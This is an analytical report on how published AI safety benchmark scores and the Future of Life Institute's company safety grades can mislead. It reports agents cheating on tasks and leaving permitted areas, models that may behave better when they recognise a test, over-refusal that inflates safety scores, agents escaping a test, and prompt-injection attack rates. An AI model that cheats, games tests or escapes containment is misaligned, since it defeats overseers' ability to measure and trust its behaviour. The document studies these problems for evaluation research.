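| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 60.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Beam | 87.6% | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 75.3% | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 83.5% | 43.4% | 1.1% |

Reflection tested every model with the same fixed attack, so even a score of 0% does not show that a model would resist an attacker who adapts.

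### Looking safe by doing less

A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on a test that counts only harmful answers. On Gray Swan's test of chemical misuse, for example, a model that refused all questions about chemistry would score 0%, the best possible score. This is the opposite of the problem with accuracy benchmarks, which reward guessing.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* covers both harmful answers and failures to comply with harmless requests. Beam refused or steered away from 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Suppose a rival refuses 95% of harmful requests but complies with only 60% of harmless ones. If 100 out of 10,000 requests are harmful, Beam would answer about 11 harmful requests and fail to comply with about 1,830 harmless ones, while the rival would answer 5 and refuse 3,960. A ranking based only on harmful answers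 would put the rival first, even though it would give six fewer harmful answers and more than 2,000 fewer useful ones. That tradeoff might be worthwhile if the harmful answers concern biological weapons, but probably not if they are rude jokes.

An agent can also score well on safety by doing little. Nemotron 3 Ultra resisted more attacks than Beam in the table, but it completed far fewer tasks, and Reflection notes that its low attack rate is partly due to not acting. Whether any developer has made a model act less often in order to rank higher can only be inferred. Training could also have this effect by accident if it penalizes harmful answers more than needless refusals.

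Weak models can also seem honest because they don't notice a chance to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) planted opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work. In one task, an agent had to work out where a photograph was taken, and the picture's data pointed to a file with the answer. The older models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro found fewer of these clues than newer models. They also acted on a smaller share of the clues they found, so ability does not explain the whole difference in cheating.

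### Choosing which tests to report

Developers that announce their own safety scores can choose which tests to mention. The choice matters because scores vary widely between tests that aim to measure the same thing.

| Model | Cheating score, Gray Swan | Cheating score, *CheatBench* |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 77.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 75% |

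Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than the other two models in both tests, so the scores are not arbitrary. But a model's score can vary by type of task within the same test. Phan and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2% of board games and 100% of knowledge work, such as preparing reports for clients. A company could truthfully advertise the first figure and leave out the second.

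A company that wanted its model to look safe could also publish the share of attack attempts that succeed and leave out the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives both. Gray Swan's automated attacker made up to 200 attempts in each scenario to get harmful help from Beam. On subjects such as cyberattacks, few attempts worked, but the attacker succeeded at least once in most scenarios. An attack with a 2% chance of success would work at least once in 200 independent attempts 98% of the time.

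### Testing many versions and choosing the settings

Reflection says Beam also underwent this automated testing throughout development. Repeated testing helps a developer find and fix problems, but it also lets the developer release the version whose score benefited most from luck. Nothing suggests that Reflection did this. The evidence of private testing on the Arena concerns users' votes, so applying it to safety scores is an inference.

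A developer can also get a better score by having its model tested under favorable settings. Phan and colleagues ran six models in each developer's own agent software and in a general-purpose program. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest average cheating rate when each model ran in its developer's software, at 41.6%, and the highest in the general-purpose program, at 96.6%. GPT-6 Astra's rate changed little, from 51.7% to 49.2%.

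Instructions also affect how often models cheat. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with ordinary instructions but 8.5% with the strictest, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. But four models cheated more under the added instructions. A single sentence can change the results. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues asked agents to show their chess ability against other players rather than to beat the best chess programs.

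Reflection's safety instruction, which tells agents to ignore commands in the material they read, reduced successful attacks on Inkling 1T from 43.4% to 1.1%. Reflection includes this instruction in its own agent software, but anyone can download Beam, and people who run it in other software don't get that protection unless they add it themselves. Reflection published the results with and without the instruction. If a company published only the lower figure, its score would describe a setting that some users don't have, much as Llama 4 Maverick's Arena score described a version that people could not download.

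### Training on known tests

Developers can train a model to behave well in situations that resemble well-known tests, and its score will then improve more than its general behavior. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that cheating on tests of coding and other agent work generally rose from one model release to the next but fell sharply with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

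The improvement was uneven. In *CheatBench*, GPT-6 Astra never cheated on software engineering tasks, but it cheated on 90% of the mathematical research tasks and all of the long calculations. Phan and colleagues also cite a September 2026 post by Dean Valentine titled "Astra and Fable still hack on simple variants of alignment evals from 2025".

These results are consistent with developers having reduced cheating mainly where familiar tests measure it, but they don't show that the developers were trying to improve a score. Coding is one of the main commercial uses of AI agents, so customers would complain about cheating there first. Some models may also be less prone to cheat on software engineering tasks, since the older GPT-5 never cheated in that category either.

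### When a model recognizes a test

A model may behave better when it detects a test than it does in ordinary use, much as drivers slow down near a speed camera. This can happen even if developers don't intend it. If training rewards good behavior mostly in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well only in those situations. Its published score would then be weak evidence of how it behaves with users.

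Phan and colleagues found that agents cheated no less often in runs where they wrote that they might be in a test of their honesty. This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that a model stops cheating whenever it detects a possible test. But a model could respond to signs of a test without writing about them. AISI found that models' written reasoning often did not mention their own cheating. Agents might also have written about tests most often in the scenarios where they were most likely to cheat, which would hide any reduction in cheating.

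Phan and colleagues also added reminders such as "Don't cheat!" to the instructions. These could reduce cheating substantially, though Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them. A reminder clarifies the rule but also suggests that someone is checking, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Either way, a test that spells out the rules may underestimate cheating in ordinary work, where people rarely list everything an agent must not do.

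### How much 25 scenarios can tell

Suppose a model cheats 4% of the time, and a tester makes 500 independent runs. The standard error of the measured rate is √(0.04 × 0.96 ÷ 500), or 0.88 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. Two models that both cheat 4% of the time would score at least 2 points apart in about one comparison out of nine.

If a developer tests five variants of a model that all have a true cheating rate of 4%, the lowest measured rate will be about 3% on average. The developer could then report a rate a quarter below the true one without having made the model any safer.

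These figures assume that the runs are independent, as they would be if each used a different scenario drawn at random. Repeated runs of the same scenario provide less information because a model tends to behave similarly each time. When Gray Swan tested Beam for cheating, Beam followed the rules in all five runs of a hacking exercise that it could complete without breaking them. When it could complete the exercise only by going outside the permitted area, it did so in four of five runs. More runs would measure these two rates more precisely but would not show what Beam does in situations that Gray Swan did not test.

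The variance of the score has two parts:

variance = (variance between scenarios ÷ number of scenarios) + (average variance within a scenario ÷ total runs)

Extra runs reduce only the second part. The table shows the approximate 95% margin of error for two models that each cheat in 4% of runs overall. Model A cheats in 20% of runs in one-fifth of all possible scenarios and never in the rest. Model B always cheats in one in every 25 scenarios and never in the others.

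| Test | Total runs | Margin for model A | Margin for model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 scenarios, one run each | 500 | 1.7 points | 1.7 points |
| 25 scenarios, 20 runs each | 500 | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| 125 scenarios, one run each | 125 | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |
| 25 scenarios, 5 runs each | 125 | 4.4 points | 7.7 points |

For model A, 500 runs of 25 scenarios give about as much information as 120 independent runs. Repeating a scenario with model B adds no information, because the only uncertainty is whether the tester included a scenario in which the model cheats.

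Most readers want to know how often a model cheats in general, and for that the number and variety of scenarios matter more than repeated runs. Repeated runs are enough for someone who only wants to know how the model behaves in those 25 scenarios.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 4.1% on the tracker, and Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5's score. Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0% is just above that range but has its own error range, so the order of these three models is uncertain. The order of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 0.8% and 1.1%, is also uncertain. Gray Swan uses the same scenarios for every model, which makes comparisons more precise than the separate ranges suggest, but a gap of 0.3 points still means little. The gaps between any of these models and Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored above 50%, are too large to be due to chance.

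### Rules for publishing scores

A public ranking is supposed to encourage better work. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will make AI companies compete on safety as well as ability, according to InternetUA. Six publishing rules would make it harder for companies to score well without making their models safer.

Testers should register their tests before they know the results. They would list the models, settings, number of runs and definition of a failure, so that nobody could later drop an embarrassing test or change what counts as a failure. This is practical even for large studies. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments involving 20,111 agents. The drawback is that testers have less freedom to correct mistakes. A tester who finds that a task is impossible, as AISI did, would have to publish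 and explain the change.

Testers should also publish every result, including those for variants tested before release. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a score of 3% came from one test or was the lowest of five. Testers should also show which tests they have not run on a model, so that readers do not compare one model's 16 results with another's eight as if they covered the same risks. But a developer may refuse to pay for tests that could embarrass it, and some published details could help attackers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) offers a partial answer to the risk of helping attackers. Anthropic gives METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to information that Anthropic will not release to everyone, and METR publishes its own conclusions.

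The ranked score should come from the version and settings that users get. If users run a model in several programs, the tester should test it in at least the developer's own software and a common alternative, and repeat the test after major updates. This is expensive, and people who start using a model on launch day may have to wait for its score. Testing the released version also cannot replace testing earlier in development. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and attacked another company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

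Publishers should report a model's score for harmful answers beside the rate at which it refuses harmless requests, and an agent's cheating score beside the share of tasks it completes honestly. A model could then no longer gain a good reputation by doing nothing. But with two numbers, often no single model wins. A publisher that combines them has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer, and people will reasonably disagree about that. Someone also has to decide which requests are harmless, which is difficult for questions about poisons or computer security.

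Testers need to keep their scenarios hidden and replace them regularly, since developers can train on any scenario they have seen. Public competitions can supply new material. Gray Swan pays people to find attacks that work, and in its competition in late November 2026 they made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. But outsiders cannot check hidden scenarios for mistakes or bias. For example, to test models with hidden instructions, Gray Swan used an automated attacker that it had trained against Claude models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that this makes comparisons between models less reliable. Testers also have to retest older models whenever the scenarios change, to keep the scores comparable. Publishing scenarios after retiring them would let outsiders check past results.

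Finally, publishers should show error ranges that reflect the variation between scenarios, not just the total number of runs. Where the order is uncertain, they should group models into bands. On the tracker's cheating test, one band might include the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. Bands would give developers less reason to test many variants for a gain of a fraction of a point, and customers less reason to choose a model because of such a gain. But bands attract less attention than a winner, and a developer whose model is just below a band would still have a strong reason to look for a lucky result.

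## Publishing safety grades for AI companies

Safety grades judge AI companies on practices that model tests can't measure, such as whether a company would delay a dangerous release or protect an employee who reported a problem. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, has published such grades since December 2024. Competition may reward companies for putting profit before safety. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to counter that incentive by putting their reputations at stake.

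### How the index works

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published plans for handling severe risks), existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Staff at the Future of Life Institute collected evidence until June 3 from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey of the companies. They gave it to seven experts on AI and its governance, who volunteered as reviewers.

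Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator and used written standards to give letter grades in the domains they knew well. In governance, for example, an A requires clear and enforceable accountability at all levels, and an F means the company has no credible system. The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

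The table compares the results with those of the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud are Chinese, and Mistral is French.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
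| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Letter grades can make a small change look important. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points, because a C+ requires a score of 2.3. If one of the seven reviewers had graded OpenAI a step lower in every domain, its score would have fallen by about 0.05. Two of the eight winter reviewers had also left the panel, and one new reviewer had joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers be frank, but readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

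Ranks can mislead even more. The institute drew attention to Meta's rise from sixth place to fourth. Meta's score improved, but it would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai had fallen below that score. Alibaba Cloud rose from eighth to sixth even though its score fell.

### Grades for what companies disclose

The grades depend heavily on what companies choose to reveal. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice.

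For example, the institute scores 29 features of each company's whistleblowing policy, which sets out how employees can report dangers without retaliation. Each feature is scored from 0 to 10, with a 0 where the institute has no information. OpenAI publishes its policy and averages 5.4. Google doesn't publish one, but averages 5.6 because it described its policy in the survey. Z.ai skipped that part of the survey and got 0, the same score it would get if it had no policy. Mistral says it has a formal policy but hasn't published it, and averages 0.5.

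Answering the survey is also one of ten indicators under information sharing. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), lowered a company's grade in that domain by one step if it did not engage with the survey. A step is about a third of a point in one of six domains, or about 0.06 points in the overall score. In the 2026 edition, reviewers decided for themselves how much an answer was worth.

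In each of the last two editions, the five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Meta began answering in the later edition and moved into the top five, while xAI stopped answering and fell out of it. This doesn't prove that answering raises a grade, because companies with better practices have more to gain by describing them. xAI also lost 0.52 points, far more than one indicator could explain. Reviewers criticized the company over reports that its model had produced sexual images of minors, and for a lack of evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

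Disclosure can also hurt a company. OpenAI was the only one to explain how outside testing of its models related to its internal use of them, and it admitted that the testing finished only after a period of broad use. Reviewers criticized this, and the institute advised OpenAI to evaluate the risks before such use. A competitor that does the same but doesn't disclose it would escape that particular criticism. Companies therefore gain most by describing the practices that make them look good.

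### Whether companies responded

Max Tegmark, who leads the institute, believes the index influences companies. He told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" and pointed out that more than half of the companies now took part (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). The table shows participation in all four editions. Its last two columns cover only the six companies that every edition graded: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

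| Edition | Companies that answered the survey | Answers from the original six | Average score of the original six |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 of 6 | 2 | 1.25 |
| July 2025 | 3 of 7 | 3 | 1.57 |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8 | 5 | 1.74 |
| July 2026 | 5 of 9 | 5 | 1.63 |

In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu answered the questions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project. OpenAI joined in the second edition, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined in the third. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) presented this as a win for transparency. Meta then joined and xAI left, so participation stopped growing.

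The index probably contributed to the early growth in survey participation, since companies would have little reason to answer a survey they didn't care about. But the institute also made the survey much easier to answer by cutting it from 85 questions to 34 after the first edition. The rise in average scores is harder to interpret because the institute changed the indicators and some of the reviewers between editions, and some of the improvement may come from companies disclosing more.

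Specific policies are a better test of whether the grades change behavior, because the Future of Life Institute tells companies how to raise them. The July 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index* found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and that it had done so after news reports about restrictive agreements with departing employees. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs too. By December, Anthropic had promised to do so, and by June 2026 it had published its policy, but the other three had not.

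*It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports that Tegmark cited Google's openness about its whistleblowing policy as an example of improvement. Google did reveal more, mainly by answering the institute's own survey, but this doesn't show that its employees became any better protected. Neither Kulp nor Axios quotes a company saying it changed a policy because of its grade.

Companies did not always continue a practice that had earned praise, either. In July 2025, reviewers commended Anthropic as the only company to have tested, in a trial with human participants, whether its leading model would help people carry out a biological attack. A year later, the institute found that no company had run such a trial on the model it was grading. These trials take much more work than publishing a policy.

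### Laws that pushed in the same direction

Companies had other reasons to publish their policies. California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most advanced models to give certain employees an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to send those who report monthly updates on the investigation. California also gives developers 15 days to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. The Illinois law also requires independent audits. In Europe, companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

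Some of the companies' own documents point to these laws. Anthropic presents its incident-reporting procedures as a way to comply with California's law and the AI Act. Meta told the institute that it was designing a way for employees to report any "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from catastrophic risks, wording almost identical to that of SB 53.

When the first index appeared in December 2024, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published safety frameworks. Meta and xAI published theirs later. But all six companies in that edition had already promised to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before they received a grade. The Future of Life Institute itself links the most recent frameworks to approaching American and European deadlines.

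In July 2025, the institute advised Zhipu and DeepSeek to publish frameworks, but neither had done so by June 2026. Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had none either. This suggests that a bad grade alone is not enough to make a company publish one, although Chinese companies may care less than American ones about a Western nonprofit's opinion. Regulation doesn't fully explain which companies publish frameworks either, because Mistral had signed the European code and still had none.

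### Pause pledges

Some companies had pledged to pause development if their models came close to specified danger levels, whatever their competitors did. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges. Under its framework, Anthropic now commits only to considering a pause, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behavior.

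A company could defend this change by arguing that if it paused alone, a less careful competitor would take the lead. The reviewers reply that if every company waits for the others, none ever has to stop. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they support having the option of a joint pause, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support one. But they would pause only if several leading companies, including Chinese ones, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify.

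The four companies that weakened their pledges were also the top four in the July 2026 index, and only one of them received a lower grade for safety frameworks than in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Google DeepMind's grade fell from C+ to C, while OpenAI's stayed at C+, Anthropic's rose from C+ to B−, and Meta's rose from D+ to C−.

The reviewers had noticed the pledges. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But the domain also covers how well a company identifies risks, measures them and assigns responsibility for them, and reviewers thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed. A company can therefore drop its most demanding promise and still raise its grade by improving the rest of the document.

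### How companies responded to environmental ratings

Environmental ratings have a longer record. In the 2010 study *How Firms Respond to Being Rated*, Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel looked at several hundred companies rated by an agency that advises socially responsible investors. The agency had started rating more companies, so the researchers could observe what happened after a company got its first rating.

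Companies with poor ratings later cut their toxic emissions more than other companies did. They responded most where improvement was cheap or where they had more to gain from it, as in heavily regulated industries. Heavy polluters may have had more room to improve, so the ratings may not have caused the whole difference.

The AI companies' behavior fits part of this pattern. Several of them took easy steps, such as answering a survey, while they weakened pledges that could have made them lose their lead. But the companies with the worst grades did not consistently improve the most. Meta and xAI had the two lowest scores in 2024. By July 2026, Meta's score had doubled from 0.65 to 1.32, while xAI's had fallen from 0.75 to 0.65.

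The evidence on AI companies is also weaker because the main record of their improvement is the grade itself, which a company can raise by disclosing more. Chatterji and Toffel could measure improvement by how much firms polluted, separately from their ratings.

### Companies that stay out

A company that refuses to answer the institute's survey still receives a grade, because the reviewers judge it on public evidence. The four companies that did not respond in 2026 received a D− and three Fs. A company therefore can't easily avoid a bad grade by staying silent, whereas a surgeon can avoid a bad result by refusing a patient.

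Evaluators who need confidential information have less power. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes terms under which any company could withdraw partway through for any reason. Participants could also remove or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR noted these changes only when it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

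Unannounced departures would bias what readers see. Suppose six companies join an assessment, and the two with the worst results leave before publication. The report could be accurate about the other four but still make the industry look safer than it is. Readers could not correct for this unless they knew that two companies had left. Even if nobody leaves, the possibility gives evaluators a reason to soften criticism to keep a company involved. But under stricter terms, companies might refuse to share confidential information at all.

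### Criticism of the grades and the graders

Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that let anyone download their models. It argued that outsiders can examine such models and businesses can add the safety controls they need. But in 2024 the institute's reviewers had criticized Meta for publishing its models, saying that people with bad intentions can easily remove the safeguards.

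Mistral has a point about at least one indicator, which measures whether developers prevent users from disabling safeguards through further training. This is much harder when people can run the model on their own computers. But the indicator is only one of nine in the current harms domain. Even if Mistral's grade for the whole domain rose from an F to a C, its overall score would increase by at most 0.33, to 0.66, which is still an F. The reviewers also marked Mistral down for having no safety framework, although it had signed the Seoul commitments.

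The index may also be unfair to Chinese companies, as the institute acknowledges. It rewards voluntary policies and public documents. These are less common in China, where companies rely more on government rules. The institute now gives reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese regulations in each domain. This should help them interpret a missing policy, but reviewers still have less evidence about these companies.

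Another concern is that the institute campaigns on some of the issues on which it grades companies. In October 2025 it gathered signatures for a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Endorsing that statement is one of the index's 37 indicators, so a company can get credit for supporting its grader's campaign. The institute also launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in February 2026, and another indicator covers companies' positions on such regulation. Axios notes that several reviewers are also advocates with serious concerns about advanced AI.

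These views don't make the grades wrong. People who worry about a danger may be the most likely to study it, and the institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. But a reader who considers superintelligence unlikely would probably give less weight to existential safety, which makes up a sixth of the overall score.

### Rules for publishing grades

Graders should list every company they approached and show which ones answered, skipped questions or withdrew. The index already reports which companies answered. An evaluator with confidential access could require companies to agree, before joining, that it will announce any withdrawal. Some companies would decline to join on those terms. A company might also have a good reason to leave, such as a legal dispute, so the announcement should include its explanation.

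Graders should grade disclosure and practice separately. When they know nothing about a practice, they should write "unknown" instead of giving a zero. Readers could then distinguish a company with a bad whistleblowing policy from one with a secret policy. Replacing zeros with "unknown" would make secrecy more attractive to a company with something to hide, so the disclosure grade needs to be as prominent as the practice grade.

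Graders should also verify companies' claims where they can. METR did this for part of a February 2026 report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR drew on material that Anthropic had not made public and concluded, in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that the report did not adequately support this claim. A grader who relied on the original report would have missed this problem. METR (2026) later said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

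Such reviews are expensive and require the company's cooperation. A grader with a small budget could check a sample of claims, concentrating on those that most affect the grades, as Massachusetts did with heart surgeons' records.

Before collecting evidence, graders should announce the cutoff date, the indicators and the weight of each one. Otherwise a company's grade can change because reviewers have changed their priorities. The institute kept 35 indicators from its winter edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use, but left the weights to the reviewers. But with fixed criteria, graders can't respond quickly to new problems, and companies can concentrate on whatever counts most. A company could also announce a policy just before the cutoff and neglect it afterwards, so the next edition should check whether it followed through.

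Publishers should emphasize how a company compares with a fixed standard rather than its rank. As Alibaba Cloud's rise shows, a company can move up only because others got worse. A company can also see from a fixed standard what it has to do to improve. But ranks attract attention, and companies may try harder when they can see a rival ahead of them, much as surgeons responded when they learned how they compared with their colleagues. A fixed standard can also be too strict to be informative. Six of the nine companies got an F for existential safety, so the grade does not distinguish Meta, which reviewers said had begun to engage with these risks, from companies that had done almost nothing.

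Finally, graders should disclose their interests beside the grades, including their funding, their campaigns and any ties between reviewers and the companies. They should not give companies credit for supporting those campaigns. The institute could argue that a company's position on superintelligence is relevant to safety, but it could report that position without grading it. Companies may use these disclosures to dismiss grades they deserve, but their complaint would be stronger if readers learned of the grader's interests from someone else.
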